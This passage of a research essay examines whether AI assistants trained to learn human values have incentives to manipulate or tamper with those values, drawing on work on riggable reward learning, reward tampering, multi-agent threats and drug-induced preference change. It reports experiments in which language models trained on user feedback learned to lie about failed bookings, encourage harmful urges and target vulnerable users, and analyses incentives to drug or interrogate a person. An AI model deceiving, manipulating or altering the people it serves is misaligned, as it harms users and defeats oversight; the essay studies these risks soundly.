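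An assistant that serves a person's initial values may still change that person's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, however, he would come to hate it, and each further step of that life would score −10 by his new values. An assistant that serves his initial values would get him writing and keep him writing even after his values had changed as a result.

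Scoring by current values gets this case right, because the assistant leaves Derek alone. Scoring by final values is stranger, because the assistant pushes Derek to write until the last step and then stops, so that he ends with his old ambition back and approves of all those years of poetry.

Defenders of assistance games have a partial answer. In the DR-MDP, a reward function scores states and actions but not changes from one set of values to another, so Derek cannot directly express a wish about what he might become. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. An assistance game can include such a wish if its θ scores states of mind. If Derek would hate to become a man who hates his work, the plan can score lower under θ, and the assistant will look for another one. But if he really would accept the misery for the sake of the poems, an assistant with a fixed θ will go ahead. Premise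 1 stops the assistant from changing people to make them easier to please, but not from changing them in pursuit of what they originally asked for.

A formula based only on states, actions and scores cannot settle these cases. Carroll and colleagues use Bob's scores in a second story, in which Diana lies tired on the couch and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The mathematics is the same as for Bob, so the formula must treat the two alike, yet many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. The designers could add the missing facts to the model, such as whether Diana signed up for the nudges, but they would first have to know which facts matter.

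### Why the choice survives when θ goes into the state

Making θ part of the state turns the game back into an ordinary MDP, with a reward for each step of the form $R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$. This does not determine which of these rules to use.

In the step where the owner drinks the tea, θ changes: she wants a garden at the start and likes bare earth at the end. The designers have to give this step a score, and the notation doesn't specify whether it is −20 or 10. The natural reading uses the values at the start of each step. This is current-value scoring again, so drugging her still scores higher in the long run.

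The designers can instead assign every state that includes a drugged owner the low score that the undrugged owner would give it. An assistance game with a fixed θ does this, so the drug scores badly in every season. The mathematics of assistance games permits either choice, so Premise 1 is a decision by the designers about whose judgement counts.

### Training on later reactions

Chatbots provide a practical test of what happens when designers choose differently, because their users already rate replies after reading them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs up or down. After each round, the replies that users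 had strongly liked or disliked became training data for the next. The team used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings, with conversations of one or two turns:

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | No mention of an error in the booking tool | To lie that the booking had gone through |
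| Advice on a first risky act, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In another test of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant in the booking setting stopped lying but learned to talk people out of travelling. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same training.

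When the model could reason in private before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. So a system may cite a person's well-being even when its training has rewarded only her approval.

These experiments show clearly that scoring by later reactions rewards whatever produces the reaction. They show less about changing people's values, because the traveller who believes the false booking still wants to travel, and the therapy user wanted the drug before the conversation began. The advice setting comes closest to a change in values, because the user is undecided and gives a rating after trying the risky act. But the experimenters arranged for the act to go well, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, where the theorem predicts more reason to influence users, but the training was too unstable to show a significant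 increase in harm.

Later work with real users supports the point about reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly to earn the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on a reply. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts. The version trained most strongly for hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It also said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its replies, up from 0.72 per cent, and sometimes repeated it turn after turn. People tend to leave a heart when they end a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. Training the model to earn hearts made them worse evidence of a good reply, even if nobody's values changed.

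*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people's own judgement shifts. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, take over the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data on user ratings, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds.

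In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent Claude's words to partners or relatives as their own, and many regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Some lost money or relationships, yet most still believed. Users' later reactions revealed the harm in the first group but mostly did not in the second, where people's own views had changed. These are small groups from observational data, and many of the believers were already suspicious, so Claude did not create their beliefs from nothing. Even so, this pattern is what makes people's final values a poor basis for judging tampering.

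### A fixed θ as welfare

Defenders can reply that they never meant θ to be what a person happens to want on the first day. They can cite Hadfield-Menell's suggestion to Filan that θ might stand for the person's welfare. Passing wants are then part of the person's state of mind, which is evaluated by θ along with everything else.

This is the best version of premise 1, and it solves many of the problems above. Alice's evening craving and her morning resolution are both evidence about her welfare, and neither automatically takes priority. Lock-in is no longer a strong objection, because the assistant no longer serves the opinions Bob had when they met. If he was already a conspiracy theorist and that was bad for him, then under a fixed θ it is better to let him recover. The *Overcooked* player can take up onions. Derek's case remains hard because it depends on whether his welfare consists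 in achieving his ambition or in being content, but the question is now what is good for him rather than which date's values to consult.

The drawback is that θ becomes harder to infer from what the assistant can observe. A person's choices show her wants fairly directly, but they reflect her welfare only through her moods, habits, mistakes and limited knowledge of herself. In the earlier example, one choice of tomato seed raised the probability that the owner is a vegetable-lover from 30 to 76 per cent, assuming that β, the reliability of her choices, was 2. If her choices track her welfare only a tenth as reliably, with β at 0.2, the same choice raises the probability to 34 per cent, and the assistant needs ten such choices to reach 76. This assumes that her behaviour is merely noisy. The problem is worse if she reliably chooses things that are bad for her, because an assistant that treats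 her choices as noisy evidence of her welfare then becomes more confident in the wrong answer with every observation.

Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a pattern of brain activity that predicts what a person will do next. The pattern might be the anticipation of ice cream, which reflects a goal, or the trigger of a tic that the person dislikes and cannot stop. Observation can establish that the pattern causes the behaviour, but establishing whether the person values the behaviour also requires an assumption about what counts as valuing. Telling whether the owner's smiles before and after the tea reflect what she values requires the same kind of assumption.

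Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers will ever obtain such a θ, and they question whether a person has a single true reward function at all. A system that inferred it from behaviour would have to correct for every bias in what people do and say, and earlier theoretical work has shown that behaviour alone is not enough, in general, to separate people's biases from their goals. A system that asked the person would need her to be fully informed, impartial and calm, an ideal condition that nobody can reach. This is a strong argument against expecting to know θ exactly, but a weaker one against premise 1, which is only the claim that we should judge the change by such a θ. An assistant might know enough about someone's welfare to rule out the drug without knowing whether she would be better off with roses.

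Psychology gives the welfare reading some support, but it doesn't support a constant θ. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that divides preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. The abstract values are the most persistent, which is roughly what a defender of the welfare reading needs. But all four layers change with age, circumstances and people's own choices, and the tools people use contribute to the change. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose giving up the fixed target and governing how AI systems influence the development of people's values. Among other things, the changes should be free of manipulation, and people should endorse them on reflection. The owner with the drug in her tea would endorse her bare yard on reflection, so this test too has to specify whether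 she reflects with the values she had before the tea or after it.

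## Whether the assistant can steer what it learns about the human

Suppose the designers have settled on a fixed θ that covers the owner's tastes, her welfare and her wishes about her own mind. The assistant still has to infer θ from what she says and does, and it can influence both. If it could make itself believe that she likes bare earth by getting her to say so, it would have little gardening to do. According to Premise 2, the assistant gains nothing this way.

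Whether the premise holds depends on how the assistant turns evidence into a reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a very general setting. An agent acts and observes for $n$ steps, which produces a complete history $h_n$. A learning process, written ρ, is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions. This definition even includes processes that nobody would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that explains the paper, describes an imaginary AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. The AI writes the easier answer on the ground, reads it and takes it as the truth.

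Two conditions separate better processes from worse ones. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the possible reward functions after a history, weighted by the probabilities that ρ gives them. Let ξ be the agent's probabilities over environments, where an environment μ is one way the world might respond to everything the agent could do. A process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ in the history, the agent can expect the same average reward function whatever policy π it follows:

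$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h_n) \quad \text{is the same for every } \pi$$

Otherwise it is riggable. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in, so that learning about the reward is learning a fact about the world. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η, linking environments to reward functions, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

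Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect her beliefs to move in a particular direction.

### Career advice from two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child earns 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what it expects each parent to say:

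| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

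If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact whichever one it asks. But if it knows how they disagree, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother and gets 10.

When the four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child cannot make "banker" more probable, yet no fact about the world settles which career is right. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking. Since that child could be in this world, banking must be the right career in it. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father shows that medicine must be the right career in this world, which contradicts the first conclusion.

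Riggable processes can lead an agent to act against every goal it might turn out to have. Suppose the child knows that the parents disagree, and that asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right. Asking her now gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives 1, so the child still asks the mother. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's reward function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process would produce it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

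Shah gives an everyday example in the Alignment Newsletter. A student expects her teacher to set a deadline for later this week, so she tries to get a later one by asking whether the project is due next week or the week after. She spends today trying to influence the teacher, even if starting the project today would be best whatever the deadline.

### Why a leading question does not pay

In an assistance game, θ is fixed before anyone acts, so it counts as a fact about the environment, and what the assistant learns about it is uninfluenceable. Shah's claim about optimal policies depends on this. The assistant can still influence what the owner says, but an answer it has influenced is weaker evidence about θ.

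Suppose again that the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the human wants roses and a 30 per cent chance that she wants vegetables, and that the right planting is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. It could ask a neutral question, which she answers correctly nine times out of ten whichever she prefers. Or it could ask, "You'd like roses, wouldn't you?" If she prefers roses, she always agrees, and if she prefers vegetables, she still agrees 80 per cent of the time out of politeness.

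| | Neutral question | Leading question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that she answers "roses" | 66% | 94% |
| Belief that she wants roses, if she says "roses" | 95% | 74% |
| Belief that she wants roses, if she says "vegetables" | 21% | 0% |
| Average belief afterwards | 70% | 70% |
| Expected reward from then planting the likelier choice | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The leading question makes the answer "roses" far more common, but the assistant's average belief stays exactly where it started. The question also lowers the assistant's expected reward by 0.14 points, because the assistant learns less from the answer. A drug that made everyone ask for bare earth would be worse still, because the assistant would learn nothing from her request. Its expected reward would stay at 0.70, before counting any harm from the drug.

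All this assumes that the assistant knows how leading its question is and allows for it. Some designs that look very similar lack this protection. In the comments on *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, the post's author describes an AI that starts out undecided between cake and death and updates on whatever the programmer tells it. The programmer's answer determines by definition which one is right, even though the process looks like updating a prior on evidence. An AI that finds death easier to supply therefore has an incentive to extract the answer "death".

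*Learning and manipulating learning* uses the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies, to show that even a careful learning procedure can be riggable. Suppose an AI investigates until it is sure which guard is truthful, then does as that guard says. If it is nearly sure and expects to hear the answer that is harder to satisfy, it does better to stop investigating, or to use the time to take control of the guard. An AI that instead asks a guard at random and believes the answer is learning properly in the formal sense, even though it picks the liar half the time. It learns what that guard would say, which is a real fact but the wrong one to act on.

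### Steering that cancels out on average

Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is meant to get a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. An agent that presses the switch and then plays white is rewarded when black wins.

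The chance that the agent ends up wanting white to win is one half with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the switch and plays to lose. Unriggability concerns only the average, so an agent can still match each goal to the circumstances where that goal is easy. Shah's student could do the same by persuading the teacher to set early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, without changing the overall mix of deadlines.

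Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments, that gives every observation the same probability and every complete history the same average reward function. An agent's expected reward depends only on these probabilities and average reward functions, so the same policies are optimal under both processes. An unriggable process is therefore also uninfluenceable if the set of environments is large enough.

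This means that some uninfluenceable process must recommend the same cheating in the chess case, because the process there is unriggable. Two possible environments are enough to build such a process. In one, white ought to win, and the coin will land heads if the agent leaves the switch alone and tails if it presses it. In the other, black ought to win, and the coin results are reversed. An agent that believed this could press the switch, lose on purpose and conclude that it had faithfully learned which colour ought to win. The definition of an uninfluenceable process rules out changing the target but does not require the target to be what anyone wanted. An assistance game also requires that the target be the owner's θ and that the assistant be right about how her behaviour reveals it.

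Unriggable processes that are not also uninfluenceable are fragile as well. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* returns to the parents whose answers are independent and equally uncertain, and lets the child find one of their diaries. If the mother's diary raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 90 per cent, asking her is worth 9.1 on average, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the child can now steer the outcome by choosing whom to ask. In the post's uninfluenceable version, a ghost with its own view of the right career possesses whichever parent the child asks, so reading the ghost's diary changes what the child expects from both parents equally. Similarly, an assistant whose evidence all comes from one fixed θ can learn any amount about its owner without gaining a way to steer.

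### Learning from what she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a repair that works on any learning process. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change its instructions. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. The repair is to have it maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, which it cannot change. It can still put whatever it likes in the envelope, but that reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

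The general method is to choose a safe policy π and define the right reward function as whatever the original process would have learned under it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

For the garden, the safe policy might be to ask the owner a plain question once a month and do nothing else. The assistant builds whatever she would have asked for if it had followed that policy. If it drugged her tea to change her answers, it would still build what she would have asked for without the drug.

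Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small gridworld, where an agent moves between squares. One square holds money, worth 10 to a banker, and another holds a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The mother and father each occupy a square, with the mother further away, and every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it reaches, and splits its belief evenly between the two careers if it asks neither parent. A counterfactual agent adopts the career that the mother would have named if it had walked straight to her, which the experimenters treat as the correct answer. The experimenters trained each agent 1,000 times under each set of beliefs.

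| What the agent believes | What the standard agent learns to do | Its reward by the correct standard | The counterfactual agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear it, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
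| They agree, but on what is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The standard agent makes different kinds of mistakes. In the top row, it wastes four steps to hear an answer it already knows, because banking becomes the official goal only once it hears that answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking. Until it asks, its rule values the money at half of 10, so it credits itself with 4.9 while earning −0.1. With four equally likely combinations, it credits itself with 5.2, but half the time the father's answer makes it pursue the wrong thing.

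The grid is tiny, and the experimenters gave each agent exact probabilities for what the parents would say. The results show which incentives follow from each rule. Predicting what a real person would have said if events had gone differently is much harder, and the experiments did not test it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares this method with the one used in CIRL. Designers of a counterfactual agent don't have to specify how values produce behaviour. If the causes of what a person says are stable, the agent can learn them from experience and use them to predict what she would have said under the safe policy. But it may ignore a correction that she would not have made under that policy. Suppose that in July the owner tastes a tomato the assistant grew and asks for more. Under the safe policy she would never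 have tasted one, so the assistant would ignore the request.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance. They would also have to define what counts as "asking" and as "a parent", a problem the paper leaves unsolved.

### When an assistant wants only better evidence

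Everitt and colleagues approach the same question with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a reason to influence something only if it can and doing so raises its reward. In the diagram, that thing must lie on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. If every path from the owner's words to the reward passes through the assistant's later actions, her words affect the reward only by informing those actions. The assistant's only reason to influence her words is then to make them more informative.

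The paper illustrates this with a gridworld where a robot should collect diamonds, but its reward function initially favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function. Standing on certain squares flips the settings that determine whether rocks or diamonds give reward. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by making both rewarding and collecting both. A robot that treats the user's correction as trustworthy evidence of a fixed intended reward has nothing to gain from changing the settings. It goes to the user as soon as it can, then collects diamonds.

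Everitt and colleagues call this second design direct learning, and they class CIRL as an example of it. Nothing the agent does has an arrow into θ, so it cannot tamper with θ. The remaining worry is tampering with the data from which it learns θ. They show that the agent's only reason to influence that data is to make it more informative about θ, provided that three assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Arrow it removes | In the garden |
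| --- | --- | --- |
| The data is private to the agent | From the data to the state of the world | Only the assistant reacts to what she says |
| The data is uninformative about how the state will change | From θ to the state of the world | Her answers show what she wants, not what will happen next |
| Rewards do not depend on the data | From the data to the reward | Nothing is better or worse merely because she said it |

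All three are less likely to hold when the data comes from a person whose brain is part of the state. Privacy fails even in the original CIRL game, because the transition function takes the human's action as an input. When the owner plants tomatoes, she gives the assistant information about her tastes and also changes the garden. The assistant may therefore have a reason to get her to plant them besides learning about her tastes. What she says can also change her brain. For example, she may become more committed to a plan after announcing it to her neighbours.

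The assistant can also learn about more than θ from her data. Her values help determine what she will do next, so what she says about gardening may help the assistant predict whether she will resist a plan, or how closely she watches the teapot. This gives the assistant another use for her answers. This failure does the least damage, though, because an assistant that predicts its owner well isn't necessarily working against her.

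The third assumption is the hardest to keep, because people care about what they have agreed to. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of an AI that may perform a helpful operation only if the patient consents. The AI then has a reason to obtain a "yes", and the basic difficulty, according to a footnote in the post, is defining legitimate persuasion and real consent. The medicine for craving raises the same problem. If it is worth 9 with the owner's agreement and −15 without it, then her "yes" is worth 24 points to the assistant, apart from anything the assistant learns from it about θ. A model can record her agreement as part of the state or score it directly, which breaks either the privacy assumption or the assumption about rewards. The defenders' reply needs her agreement to count in θ, and that gives the assistant a reason to influence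 her answer.

None of these failures lets the assistant gain by deceiving itself about θ, so premise 2 still holds in the form the reply depends on. But they give the assistant other reasons to control what its owner says. Protection against such control has to come from θ, for example if θ assigns no value to a "yes" that a drug produced.

The usual human model creates a separate difficulty. Everitt and colleagues note that CIRL treats the person's actions as Boltzmann-rational, which does not describe data the agent has tampered with. An assistant using that model would not account for having obtained a "yes" by drugging the person. They also warn that a direct learner's inferences are highly sensitive to its prior and human model.

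### Interrogation

Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent seeking better evidence about its user's preferences might forcefully interrogate her. Uninfluenceable learning does not prevent this, since an interrogation may reveal her preferences sooner without pushing the agent's conclusion in any direction.

In the garden example, knowing for certain whether she wants roses or vegetables would raise the assistant's expected reward from 0.7 to 1, so it would accept up to 0.3 points of harm to find out. If the project mattered a thousand times as much, it would accept up to 300 points. It would then interrogate her even if the interrogation scored −20 under θ, unless some gentler method worked nearly as well.

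A drug that made her more candid would serve the same purpose. Unlike the drug in the tea, it would make her words more reliable, so an assistant whose only goal was accurate evidence could have a reason to give it to her. Doing so would also be tampering if the drug temporarily changed what she wants, for example by removing her wish for privacy.

A very capable assistant could often learn enough by watching and asking, so it would be unlikely to start with forced interrogation. The danger is greatest when a lot depends on a detail the owner can't or won't explain.

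### Other people's assistants

Premise 2 concerns an assistant's own learning, but a real owner may have a neighbour who also has an assistant. Although the neighbour's assistant gains nothing by confusing itself about what the neighbour wants, it might gain a lot by confusing the owner's assistant about what the owner wants, for instance if the neighbour would prefer that she didn't plant trees.

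Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, analyse this with a game about vaccines. There are two teams, each made up of a person and an assistant that must learn what the person wants. A person's θ is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward for making $N_1$ vaccines of one type and $N_2$ of the other is

$$R = \theta N_1 + (1-\theta) N_2$$

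Each person states which type of vaccine they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The threat makes the other team's human lie about their preference, so that team's assistant learns the wrong goal and makes what the threatening assistant's team wanted.

Ward and colleagues propose that assistants should assume people's values are similar. If the two θs differ by less than 1/18, making the threat no longer helps. Fifty of each type is worth 50 to anybody, while 90 of the first type is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9. When the two people honestly state different preferences, their θs lie on opposite sides of one half. If they are also less than 1/18 apart, both lie between 4/9 and 5/9, so both people do better with fifty of each type. The assistant that might have made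 the threat now has a reason to let the other person speak, because it can learn something about its own human from her honest answer.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is limited. The assumption may be false, and the other person's answer is less useful once an assistant is confident about its own goal. The remedy could also lead an assistant to use the other person as an "information pump", which brings back the problem of interrogation. A commenter on the blog version, *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, objected that the benefit is temporary because the assistant starts manipulating once it has learned all it can. The proposal therefore works best early on, when assistants know least about the people they serve.

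The blog version also includes a result that an observer learns nothing about a person's preferences from her behaviour if a manipulator can make her behave in any way it chooses and does not care which kind of person ends up behaving in which way. In practice manipulators have limits, so the observer may lose less information. But the observer can lose information even when no manipulation has taken place, if it cannot tell whether any has. If the neighbour's assistant might have reached the teapot, the owner's assistant has less reason to believe her when she says she has changed her mind, even if she really has.

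### Distorting evidence and changing the brain

Even a single assistant with perfect evidence may have a reason to alter a human's brain. A reader replying to *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that is rewarded according to how much its human teacher smiles. The reward function is fixed in advance and the agent is certain of it, so nothing the agent does can change what it learns. This learning process is unriggable and also meets the definition of uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

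In a causal diagram, the owner's brain can affect the assistant's reward by two routes. In the first, her brain affects her words, which affect the assistant's beliefs, which affect what it does. Premise 2 covers this route, where the assistant can gain only by learning more. The second route goes directly from her brain to the reward, because θ scores her states of mind as well as the yard. The claim that the assistant wants only informative data doesn't apply to the second route, because that claim is about what the assistant does to her words as evidence.

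An assistant that doesn't distort what it learns about the owner may still give her the drug that makes her love weeding. If it already knows θ exactly, it has nothing left to learn and so no evidence worth distorting. Yet if θ gives no weight to tampering, the assistant still drugs her to get a neater garden. If θ gives positive weight to a contented brain, however the contentment came about, the assistant may have reason to drug her even if there are no weeds.

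## Whether people do object to having their values changed

Premise 3 holds only if the owner objects to tampering with her values, and objects strongly enough to outweigh whatever she would gain from it. Evidence about people can test this. Her objection also has to be reasonably stable and cover the methods an assistant might use, including ones nobody has imagined yet.

### Wanting to want something

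The standard account of such attitudes is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to have or do something, such as wanting to smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to crave cigarettes. Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagined a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but who has no wish to take the drug.

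Frankfurt compared two addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates the craving and fights it, while the other, the willing addict, is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. After the tea, the owner resembles the willing addict, because she likes bare earth and is happy that she does. On Frankfurt's account, she then has little to complain about. In a later essay, he argued that how someone came to identify with a desire doesn't affect whether she acts on it freely.

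An objection to tampering is largely an objection to how the desire was formed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish a "preference-change preference", which is about how preferences form, from a "meta-preference", which is about which preferences one has. Suppose the owner has always wished she enjoyed weeding. She doesn't object to the result of the weeding drug, so only an objection to the method can keep it out of her tea. She can object to both the method and the result of the drug that makes her love bare earth.

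### Whether the objection is stable

Under a fixed θ, the owner's objection doesn't have to last after she takes the drug, but it does have to be settled beforehand, and what people say they want often isn't. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when the description gave the number who survive instead of the number who die, although the two descriptions were equivalent. The owner might likewise reject the drug if it is described as "a drug that stops you wanting a garden" but accept it as "a medicine that helps you enjoy your yard".

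One way to judge whether a person objects to having her values changed is to ask what she would say if she were calm, fully informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that this standard reflects a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences should count, since some people feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives.

Deep brain stimulation, used mostly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, offers a practical test of stability. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device sends current through them. The current can also change a patient's mood and willingness to take risks, and most of these effects fade within hours after it is switched off. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine a patient, Ruth, who has to choose between two operations for bowel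 cancer. She understands her options equally well whether her stimulator is on or off, but when it is on she is gloomy and refuses the harder operation, which might prolong her life. When it is off, she feels able to face that operation.

Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask such patients twice, once in each state. If the answers match, the stimulation has not affected the choice. If they differ, somebody has to decide which to follow, and each of the five ways they consider has a drawback:

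| Answer to follow | Drawback |
| --- | --- |
| The one she gives in her usual state | Her usual state may change after the treatment |
| The latest | It may come from a setting she has hardly lived with |
| The earliest | She has had the least time to think |
| The one she gives after hearing her recorded reasons from the other state | She has no neutral state in which to judge them |
| The one she gives in both states, once doctors have redesigned the options | The redesign may leave her little to choose between |

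Under the first two rules, the drug in the owner's tea would be justified once it had taken hold, because being drugged would then be her usual state and her latest answer would come from it. The third rule protects her, but Meier and D'Sa note that it would need a new legal mechanism, because in England and Wales an earlier decision does not bind a patient who can still decide for herself. The legal test is whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. The drugged owner could probably do all of this. Drugging her was a crime, but the test concerns how she handles information and would not reveal how she came to like bare earth.

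Advance directives cover people who fail the test. They let someone refuse treatments now in case she cannot decide later, even though she may see things differently by then. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days. He supposes that while she was well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and he argues that her doctors should respect it. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this would sacrifice Margo as she is now to values she no longer holds. Someone who agrees with Dworkin can tell the assistant to uphold its owner's earlier objection even though she is now content. On Dresser's view, one can still condemn the drugging, but there is less reason to reverse it once the owner is happy.

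### Changes that medicines already cause

Doctors sometimes change what patients want without meaning to. Dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine, help people with Parkinson's disease move. Some people who take them develop an impulse control disorder, such as compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or eating. The medical news outlet MDedge reported on an international study that counted current cases among 3,090 patients. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) followed patients for up to five years and counted new cases among the 306 who had no such disorder at the start.

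| | Patients on dopamine agonists | Patients not on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsive gambling at the time of the study | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four disorders at the time of the study | 17% | 7% |
| A new impulse control disorder within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |

The last row compares patients who had ever taken the drugs with patients who never had. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports that between 0.9 and 2.5 per cent of the general public gamble compulsively at some point in their lives. Compulsive gambling is thus an uncommon effect of the drugs, though compulsions as a whole are common.

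These patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But Corvol found that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* found that the drugs also more than doubled the odds of a disorder in people who took them for benign tumours of the pituitary gland, although the data on gambling alone were too sparse to be sure of any effect.

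It is harder to tell whether the patients object. Doctors define these disorders as a failure to resist an impulse, so many patients are presumably like Frankfurt's unwilling addict: they have new cravings but judge them as they would have before. That supports premise 3, because their objection has survived a physical change in what they crave.

Yet few patients raise the problem unless a doctor asks. Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour*, note that a patient may not realise the medicine is the cause. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, gave questionnaires to 42 patients and to someone close to each of them. The two sets of answers did not differ consistently. But five patients reported enough symptoms to count as having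 a disorder, and for three of them the other person's answers showed none. Staubo and colleagues speculate that the worst-affected patients may hide the problem, out of shame or because they don't want to give up a drug that lets them move. An assistant could therefore be wrong to take a patient's silence as either consent or unawareness.

### How much people will trade for it

Some patients knowingly accept a change in themselves. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had been treated with deep brain stimulation for three years. The stimulation let him move but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the ability to make his own decisions, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned but he could not leave his bed,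 and no setting gave him both sound judgement and the ability to move.

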